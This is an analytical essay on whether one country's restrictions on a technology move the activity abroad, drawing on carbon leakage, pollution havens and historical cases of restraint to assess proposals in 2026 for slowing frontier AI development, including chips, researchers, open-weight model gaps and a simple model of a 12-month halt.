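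The measured effects also differ by type of activity. Chen and colleagues pooled the after-the-fact studies and found that carbon markets had no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods or on how much companies shifted emissions between their own plants. They did find a significant shift of investment to places without a carbon market. This shift appeared even in China's regional pilot schemes, within about three years and at an average price of only $5 per tonne. Many of these studies counted subsidiaries or investments, so they show that some investment moved but do not give a displacement rate.

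Studies differ on whether the EU's carbon market moved production abroad. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, found that the market led regulated manufacturers to cut emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable fall in their economic activity and no evidence of outsourcing. *What Can Undermine a Carbon Tax?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found that the share of carbon-regulated products that French companies bought from outside the EU rose by 4.3 percentage points between 2004 and 2019. Both results can be true, because a carmaker may switch to foreign steel even if EU steelmakers outsource nothing. An analysis on VoxEU also found that heavily emitting activities grew outside the EU as regulated industries inside it cut their emissions.

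Models may give higher rates than measurements because they include effects that a study of one industry's trade would miss, such as the effect of lower world fuel prices. But models' results depend on their assumptions. In the review, models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models did.

The EU also gave vulnerable industries most of their emission permits free during the years that researchers have studied most. The low measured leakage rates therefore partly reflect a policy designed to prevent leakage. A carbon price is also much milder than a ban, since a company can pay it and keep operating. These studies are good evidence against assuming that every restriction moves the activity abroad, but they are a poor guide to the effects of an outright ban.

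### Where polluting industry invests

The *pollution haven hypothesis* is the idea that dirty industries move to countries with weak rules. Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, concluded from earlier research that strict rules do affect where some polluting and energy-intensive industries build plants, at least in the short run. But the effects are small compared with general trends in production.

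More recent work on foreign investment broadly agrees. Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental regulation and FDI*, examined 79,696 foreign investment projects in manufacturing between 2003 and 2018. They used a survey of business executives to measure how strict each country's environmental rules were. Stricter rules had no significant effect on total investment into or out of a country. But in polluting industries, stricter rules in rich countries were associated with more investment in poorer ones.

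Across all industries, companies facing stricter rules at home bought more foreign businesses but did not build significantly more new plants abroad. Counts of acquisitions can overstate how much production moved, because an acquisition may change only who owns a plant, as when Enel bought into Spanish reactors that were already running. *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location* (Saussay and Sato, 2024) found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two countries led to 3.2% more cross-border acquisitions, and the same caution applies to that figure. The paper's simulations suggest that a carbon price in one country would have only a modest effect.

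Industries can also move for reasons unrelated to environmental rules. Tillväxtanalys, a Swedish government agency that evaluates growth policy, notes that emission-intensive production was already shifting to developing countries before the Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005. It considers China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001 more important than the protocol. The research behind the ProMarket article tested South Asia's exports industry by industry and found that they were not the clear case of a pollution haven they had appeared to be.

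Battery recycling is a clearer example of displacement. The United States made its limit on airborne lead ten times stricter in 2009, while Mexico kept its limit the same. After several years of little change, American exports of used batteries to Mexico rose fourfold by the end of 2014, according to NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021). Value added in Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62% in the previous five years. Both conditions held here, because Americans still had old batteries to dispose of and Mexican plants could take them at lower cost.

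### EU regulation and the research gap with the United States

Europe spends a smaller share of GDP on research and development than the United States, and the gap grew from 0.8 percentage points in 2005 to 1.4 in 2023. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper published by the London School of Economics in July, attributes only 1.7% of the gap to regulatory stringency.

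The estimate comes from data on 33 countries over 19 years. Tomić and Dragičević calculated how research intensity varies with six factors, then how much of the gap is explained by differences in each. The 95% confidence interval for regulation's share runs from −4.0% to 9.7%, so the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Tomić and Dragičević attribute much larger shares to fragmented capital markets (51%), the mix of industries (48%) and public research spending (34%).

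The six percentages add up to about 155%, so they can't be read as shares of one total. Some of the factors may also be results of regulation. If strict rules discourage technology companies, Europe will have fewer high-tech industries, and the loss will be counted under the mix of industries. The measure of regulation is an OECD index of rules that affect competition in product markets, which is a poor proxy for a ban on a particular technology. Other kinds of rule may matter more. SUERF's *Why Europe lags behind in high tech sectors* examines job protection and the quality of government, which affect how costly it is to start a risky business or scale one back.

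Tomić and Dragičević also compared patents before and after three EU policies. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, European patents in privacy technology grew by 23% and American ones by 47%. European patents grew faster when they counted only those with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three countries, which they treat as a sign of quality. But this filter may favour Europe, because a team from Belgium, France and Germany passes it and a team from three American states does not. They also compared artificial intelligence patents in 2021 with those of the previous five years. The EU adopted its AI Act only in 2024, so this comparison cannot show the effect of complying with it.

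Their evidence against a brain drain has a similar weakness, because it cannot show how many people emigrated. In 2022, American residents contributed to the equivalent of 98 AI patents owned by European applicants, while European residents contributed to 77 owned by Americans. These figures show which countries' companies use inventors abroad, but they classify inventors by where they live, so a French scientist who has moved to California counts as American.

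The paper is therefore useful evidence against blaming regulation in general for Europe's research gap, and is consistent with how American science and customers attracted German drug companies. It does not show that strict rules on one technology are harmless. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, warns that excessively strict rules can deter investment or drive companies out, and argues that flexible requirements and enough time to adapt reduce this risk.

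### Which cases people remember

People are more likely to remember companies that leave than companies that stay. BASF's move to North Carolina made news, but companies rarely announce that they are keeping a laboratory in Ghent. Companies that want a rule changed also have a reason to publicise their departure.

Suppose a restriction ends 40 equal-sized projects at home and 10 of them restart abroad. The displacement rate is 25%. A newspaper that reports only the 10 that moved, because the other 30 have no new location to report on, gives the impression that the restriction moved everything.

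Technologies that fail everywhere also make the effects of restrictions harder to judge. Trials of GM crops with altered nutrients became less common in both America and Europe, but someone who looked only at Europe would have blamed the moratorium. The supersonic airliner is unusual because two foreign programmes continued and showed how poor the market was. Without them, many Americans might still believe that Congress had given away a valuable industry.

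Researchers also face a selection problem, because they need cases with a sudden change in the rules and good data on both sides of the border. Battery recycling had both, and Tanaka and colleagues found that displacement can be large. They note that there had been little evidence of such displacement from rich to poor countries, despite widespread concern. One well-suited case is not enough to establish how common it is.

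The bias can also understate displacement. A list of departures misses a start-up that chooses another country from the beginning and a multinational that hires its next engineer in India. The French companies that replaced European suppliers with non-European ones did not close a factory or move their headquarters, and economists found the change only in import records.

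## How the precedents are used in the debate over slowing AI

Some American politicians now argue that somebody will build artificial intelligence anyway, as Senator Howard Cannon argued about supersonic airliners in 1971. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

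### The argument that slowing hands over the lead

Other Republicans took the same position. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead. Both remarks appear in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, calls this concern about China the main argument against regulation.

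None of these officials was reported as citing a civilian technology that had moved abroad after a restriction. The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) does use a precedent, but a military one, the nuclear arms race. He argues in *The AI danger that matters most?* that falling behind would be worse in the AI race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, America could have caught up by building them faster. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind might never recover, according to Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

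A country can also lose some of its lead without any work moving abroad. If it is six months ahead of its rival and stops work for three months while the rival continues as before, its lead halves, but the displacement rate is zero. Evidence that restricted industries often stay in the country therefore doesn't fully answer Thiessen.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Many people who want to slow AI accept part of his argument. Chinese experts quoted by Qi conclude that both American camps want to contain China.

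### Studies of technologies that countries held back

Researchers who are more optimistic about restraint draw on a wider range of history. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly affect others. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking colleagues and searching published work, then answer a standard set of questions about each one they choose.

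The group has investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what each cost:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic |

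The group lists GM crops and fracking as plausible cases it has not investigated, both with the qualification "in some countries". It looks for actors who held back, so Italy counts as an example even though it imports French nuclear power. The cases therefore show that a country can give up a valuable technology, but not that the world then has less of it. They also cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because the group did not collect failed attempts in the same way.

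In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the case studies, disputes the claim that a long halt to AI would require a worldwide police state to keep research from moving to countries with looser rules. His main counterexample is American nuclear power. In 1973 the government expected it to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulators kept adding safety requirements until new plants became uneconomical. No reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023, while the rest of the economy continued to grow.

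Heninger argues that these rules also slowed nuclear research in other countries, which still build reactors designed before 1970. The basic reactor types do date from before 1970, but Siemens and Framatome began designing the EPR reactor in 1989. France and China also kept building reactors when America had almost stopped.

Heninger's explanation is that most innovation in an industry takes place in one or a few cities, and that such a cluster seldom moves abroad when regulation destroys it. European research on GM crops partly fits this explanation, since some companies switched to other work instead of leaving. BASF's shift of research to its American laboratories fits less well. Heninger does not count how many clusters closed or trace where their work went, and he presents the essay as an intuition that history makes plausible. He also considers it much easier to prevent an innovation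 than to stop other countries from copying one that already exists. Frontier AI falls between these cases, because the next generation of models does not exist yet but many companies know roughly how to build it.

Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, drew lessons from the three case studies in the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He gives most weight to social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. Norms are usually local, which is why France built reactors and Italy did not. But scientists work across borders, and their opposition has held back geoengineering research in many countries. Korzekwa doubts that a similar taboo would work for AI, because so many people have built careers in the field.

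He also argues that limiting the use of a technology slows its development. Manufacturers normally learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them, so fewer American reactors meant less learning. If foreign builders would have benefited from that learning, the displacement rate could be negative.

Korzekwa is most unsure whether anyone in these cases was really tempted to pursue the technology. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell, whereas AI companies expect to keep a large share of the value they create. He warns that his summary sounds more confident than he is.

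The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). They include a planned Soviet computer network, French hovertrains, and English sawmills, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Many of the others are weapons. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they don't see the technologies that were never built, or assume these would have failed anyway. This bias is real, but a list of abandoned projects has the opposite bias, and Maas does not estimate how common restraint is.

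He also doubts that AI shares the features that made restraint easier. Abandoned technologies often needed years of investment before they earned anything, depended on a single institution, or were unpopular. The Boeing 2707 had all three. AI already has paying customers, and several companies compete to build it.

Another comparison looked at protests against six technologies, including GM crops and nuclear power. It estimated that protests raised the probability of Europe's GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and the probability of Germany's final nuclear exit by 10 to 30 points. These figures are little more than informed guesses, because the author spent only two to four hours researching each case. The author had also joined protests against AI. The estimates concern why governments adopted restrictions, not what happened abroad afterwards.

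### Whether progress jumps after a pause

Some researchers worry that a temporary pause would make AI more dangerous. Computer chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could train much more powerful models as soon as it ended. People call this stored-up potential *overhang*. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, followed by a pause with an outside cause and then a rapid return to the trend.

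The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not fully resume until 1963, when drivers first broke the record in jet-powered cars. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but did not quite reach the old trend. The jump was clearer for optical cables, but technical problems had caused that pause. Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He found no data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

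Heninger suggests several reasons such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers move to other fields in the meantime. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips would improve more slowly.

The search is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of graphs, because few technologies have had a sudden pause imposed from outside, so there were few opportunities for a jump. Heninger was also considering a worldwide ban, whereas after a unilateral pause a country can catch up by copying what others did in the meantime. This may have helped American stem cell research recover.

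### The proposals of 2026

None of the main proposals of 2026 would stop AI development in one country. They range from steps that a single company can take to agreements between rival governments:

| Proposal or step | Who would act | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own measures | One company | Outside evaluators inside the company; a six-week delay before training its next model |
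| Amodei's proposed law | The United States | Mandatory risk assessments, audits and a wait before a new model helps build the next |
| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democratic countries | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Several countries, with American support | Developing tools for slowing AI, without yet using them |
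| US–China cooperation | Two rival governments | A hotline for reporting AI incidents |

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatories from AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. The letter describes every company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI in case they are needed.

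In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators in each company, coordination among democratic countries, and finally an attempt to include authoritarian ones. On 30 November he outlined American legislation. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), it would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would allow the government to block training or releases.

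If Congress passed such a law before other countries did, it would be a unilateral restriction, though closer in severity to a carbon price than to China's ban on Bitcoin mining.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses making small custom models could not. In September he had asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Neither objection depends on China. Exempting small models might meet the first, which concerns domestic competition, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates consider some of those models risky too. The letter answers the second, because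 a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors.

Suspicion of the companies extends beyond the White House. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that regulation can change the course of AI, but points out that Anthropic is winning the current race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

Others want to start with an international agreement. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, urged the United States and China to make safety a shared priority. AI was at the top of the agenda when Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to meet in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House then took steps to set up the incident hotline and encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may help contain an accident, but it doesn't commit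 either country to slowing down.

### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

Most of the earlier restrictions affected one product or field, and customers often had a close substitute. European farmers could plant conventional maize, and German coal plants could replace reactors. AI is a general-purpose technology that companies in almost every industry can use. If American companies fell well behind, many of their customers would have reason to buy foreign models. Regulators would also find AI harder to identify than a power station. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

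AI also has military value, which stem cells and GM crops largely lacked. A government may pay for a technology it considers vital to its security even if no private customer will. Britain and France kept financing Concorde at a loss for weaker reasons than national security. A lack of commercial demand is therefore less likely to stop AI development abroad than it was to stop supersonic airliners.

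The largest difference is that AI can speed up its own development, which none of the earlier technologies could do to a comparable degree. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went in four years from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Both sides use this fact. Thiessen concludes that a lost lead could be permanent, whereas Amodei fears that progress will outrun people's ability to control the models. If Thiessen is right, the American recovery in stem cell research gives little reason to expect one in AI. But a permanent lead also requires the leader to improve faster than others can copy its work, and so far Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones.

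Finally, the worst harm people fear from AI is global, and a single system might be enough to cause it. The risks of nuclear waste grow roughly with the number of power stations, so each country that closes its reactors reduces those risks somewhat. Korzekwa argues that if one AI system could cause a catastrophe, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

The main benefit of slowing down would then be delay. In the earlier example, a country six months ahead could postpone the first dangerous system by at most six months, because after that its rival would build one. A longer pause would help only if it also slowed the rival, for instance because the rival was copying the leader's work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A country with a six-month lead could gain that much time only if its rival slowed down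 too.

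## Whether AI work would move if one country slowed

Customers clearly want to pay for frontier AI, so if the United States halted development, whether the work moved abroad would depend on what developers there could supply. They would need researchers, money, chips and customers, and some of these cross borders much faster than others. A customer can change models in minutes, while a large data centre takes years to build.

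### Researchers

The United States employs more leading AI researchers than any other country, but most of them began their studies elsewhere. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, traced the careers of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Of roughly the top fifth of these researchers, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, but 47% had earned their first degree in China and only 18% in the United States.

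Few of the Chinese researchers in America have gone back. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, looked up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. They stayed as relations between the two countries worsened, but American companies were offering some of the best-funded work in the field, and a halt would remove that attraction. A legal limit on training frontier models would also rule out the option that stem cell scientists who stayed in America had after 2001, which was to continue with private or state money.

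American visa rules already give companies a reason to hire abroad. Since September 2025, employers have had to pay $100,000 for most new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. Glennon's study of earlier visa refusals suggests that multinationals will fill some of these jobs at their foreign offices. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Zurich, so some researchers could leave the United States without changing employer.

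Chinese developers depend less on returning emigrants than one might expect. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

### Companies and their money

A young company can relocate quickly. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The Chinese government opened a review of the sale the following month, so a company that leaves a country may still be subject to that country's government.

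A large American developer would find it harder to leave. Most of its staff and computing capacity are in the United States, and Congress could make a halt apply to American companies wherever they train their models. Investors could move their money more easily, but probably not to China, because American rules have restricted investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Britain, France, Canada and the Gulf states would be more likely destinations, but they are further behind than China, so developing a frontier model there would take longer.

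### Chips and data centres

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample and China 15%, though the sample covered only a fraction of the world's capacity.

Nvidia and other American companies design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. American export rules can apply to these chips even if they never enter the United States, so the American government could attach conditions to chips both at home and abroad. Without such conditions, American companies could continue training AI models in foreign data centres. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, which needs American permission for its chips.

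The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, case by case instead of refusing them by default. Chinese companies also rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia, because the controls have mainly covered shipping chips, not using them over a network.

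If these controls stayed in place during an American halt, Chinese developers could not simply buy the idle American chips, the way foreign miners could buy Chinese mining machines after the 2021 ban. But American developers are the chip industry's largest customers, and if they bought fewer chips, chips would be cheaper for everyone still allowed to buy them. Nvidia would also have more reason to lobby for permission to sell to China.

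### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Users can switch fastest of all, and a case in Italy directly tested how they respond when a government cuts them off. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Because the order came suddenly and neighbouring countries kept their access, difference-in-differences was a natural way to measure the effect.

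*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracked more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Italians also searched Google more often for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and more of them used bridges to Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

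Later estimates of the effect on programmers were smaller or mixed. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work. The data in these studies don't show who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, so the estimates probably understate the effect of actually losing access. However, many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, and some people who searched for a VPN may not have used one.

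The Italian case is good evidence that some people look for a way around a block within days. It is weaker evidence of whether they would switch to a foreign competitor, because ChatGPT was already foreign and had few rivals in early 2023. The block also removed a product people were using, whereas a halt to training new American models would leave the existing ones available. Customers would therefore have little reason to switch until foreign models became better or cheaper.

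### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Customers had more alternatives by June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department acted under export controls on 12 June, and the models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), an American legal institute, describes Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5 and says the government banned foreigners from using it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) treats the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system. The government has not published its framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

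No good data appear to exist on what customers did during those 19 days. The withdrawal was also a poor test of whether work would move. Fable 5 had been available for only about three days, too short for most companies to come to depend on it, and customers could return to older Claude models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Customers looking for the newest American alternative therefore also faced restrictions.

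Usage after the models returned would also be hard to interpret. Mehta (2026) reported in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that from 8 July subscribers had to pay separately for each use of Fable 5, so a fall in use could reflect the price rather than a lasting move to competitors. A better study would compare daily use of several models by country, with a longer record from before the withdrawal.

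The episode may still have changed what foreign customers expect. On 30 June, the day before Anthropic's models returned, the political risk forecaster Stratfor warned that American limits could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, connects the American controls with AI sovereignty, the wish of other countries to control the models they rely on. A company that fears losing access might keep a second supplier ready without moving any work to it yet.

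Foreign customers now have a stronger alternative than they did in June. In October the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of AI performance (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot then released the model's weights, so customers could run it without the company's servers.

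A switch could also increase the harm from each use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks. The displacement rate could therefore be higher for misuse than for customers, as it can be higher for emissions than for production.

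### How far behind the follower is

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a broad index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own broad index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, covers only hacking and computer security. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested security skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete.

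| Source | Skills tested | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Broad | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Broad | Best models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Long tasks | Several, to September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Computer security | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Computer security | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

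Raschka's estimate of three months and Barry's of six to seven differ partly because a model can be closer to the frontier in general than in computer security, and partly because they measured different models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after Barry's analysis. Franzen reports that the model is strong in software security, so the security gap may have narrowed since that analysis.

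The lag depends on the measurement date, even for a single model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. An average over several months smooths out such changes.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones can depend on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the gap. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April, a score of 151.6, with a range of about 148 to 159. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, released by OpenAI eight months earlier, and the top is roughly level with April's best closed models.

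For an American halt, the relevant gap is between the United States and the best foreign developer, whether or not that developer publishes its weights. Open-weight models are an imperfect substitute because some are American, such as Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind, and some leading Chinese models are closed. In April, however, Epoch AI scored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max slightly below the open Kimi K2.6, so the best Chinese open-weight model is a reasonable stand-in. None of the measurements includes unreleased models, so the true gap is larger if American companies have held back more powerful models than Chinese companies have.

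### How much the follower learns from the leader

A halt would slow foreign developers if they depend on American work. They can learn from published research and from released products. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and developers everywhere used it. American companies now reveal less, but competitors can still see from a successful product what is possible. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025, by Raschka's figures 130 days later.

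American open weights are probably less important to the leading Chinese developers, because their own open-weight models are better. A halt also could not take back American weights that had already been released, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Foreign developers can also train on a leading model's answers, a method called *distillation*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter export controls, and the number of exchanges is not a measure of how much their models improved. Distillation probably helps a follower approach the leader more than it helps the follower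 pass it. During a halt, the follower could keep learning from the leader's last model but would have no better one to copy.

The steady gap between open models and the leading models is indirect evidence that open-model developers depend on the leaders. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, estimates that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind, longer than recent measurements suggest, and finds it remarkable that developers with far smaller budgets have kept the gap so stable. If these developers had learned nothing from the leaders, they would probably have fallen further behind. But the gap could also be steady because all developers benefit from the same chip improvements and published research.

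In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which fits the idea that following is easier than leading. A follower that is catching up quickly may therefore not keep that pace once it leads. Nobody appears to have measured how much followers' progress depends on the leader. Some dependence is plausible, since Moretti and colleagues found that public research in one country raises private research in others.

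### A 12-month halt

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this unknown. Suppose the leader halts for 12 months and the follower is three months behind. Without the halt, the world's best model would advance by 12 months over the year, measured in months of work at the leader's old pace.

If the follower keeps up the leader's old pace, it draws level after three months and then advances for another nine. The world frontier ends the year three months behind where it would have been. If the follower's pace halves without a leader to learn from, it needs six months to draw level and then adds only three months of progress in the other six. The frontier ends nine months behind. In general:

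delay = length of halt × (1 − follower's pace) + initial gap

The follower's pace is a share of the leader's old pace. The delay cannot be less than zero if one counts only time gained, or longer than the halt, because the leader's last model still exists. In months:

| Follower's pace during the halt | Delay if 3 months behind | Delay if 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 125% | 0 | 4 |
| 100% | 3 | 7 |
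| 75% | 6 | 10 |
| 50% | 9 | 12 |
| 25% | 12 | 12 |

In the 100% row, the displacement rate is zero if the follower would have matched the leader's pace anyway. In the 50% row, the leader loses 12 months of progress and the follower loses six, so the displacement rate is −50%. In the 125% row, researchers, money and customers have moved abroad and sped up the follower, so the displacement rate is 25%. That is enough to cancel the whole delay if the follower started three months behind.

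A follower is less able to offset a short halt. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for three months while the follower keeps to its old pace, the follower only catches up, and the frontier is delayed by the full three months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days, such as the one Amodei proposes between models, would therefore delay the frontier by about its full length. But it would use up most of a three-month lead, so the next wait would cause much less delay.

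This example may also halve the follower's pace too early. If distillation lets the follower keep full speed until it catches up, and its pace halves only then, it adds 4.5 months of progress in the remaining nine months, and the delay is 7.5 months instead of nine.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer substantially:

- A follower that takes the lead could accelerate, because better AI speeds up AI research.
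- There are several followers, and they can learn from one another.
- Customers who switch bring revenue, which pays for research. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert treats the long-run contest as a question of economics more than ability.
- The follower may be unable to get enough chips, or may stop too if the leader does.
- The leader can catch up after the halt, particularly if the follower publishes its weights.

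It also measures only time, and a year in which the leading model comes from a less careful developer may be more dangerous than an ordinary year, even if that model is less capable.

### Countries that are not in the lead

A halt by a country behind the leader would barely delay progress at the world frontier, because the leader would continue. The country would lose some of its own AI industry, and its users could switch to foreign models immediately. Its researchers would also have better-funded places to go than American researchers would have if the United States halted.

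China, in second place, would gain almost no delay by stopping alone, but it could make an American halt more effective by joining it. In the example, if the United States halts for 12 months and China, three months behind, keeps up the old pace, the frontier is delayed by only three months. If China stopped too, and the next country were nine months behind the United States, the delay would be nine months.

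A few countries could slow AI work worldwide without leading in AI models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. Restricting either company's sales would reduce the global supply of new chips, and competitors would need years to replace the restricted company.

Other countries have less influence on the pace of development but can still affect how companies treat their citizens. Before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users more information about how it handled their data, let them object to the use of that data in training, and added an age check.
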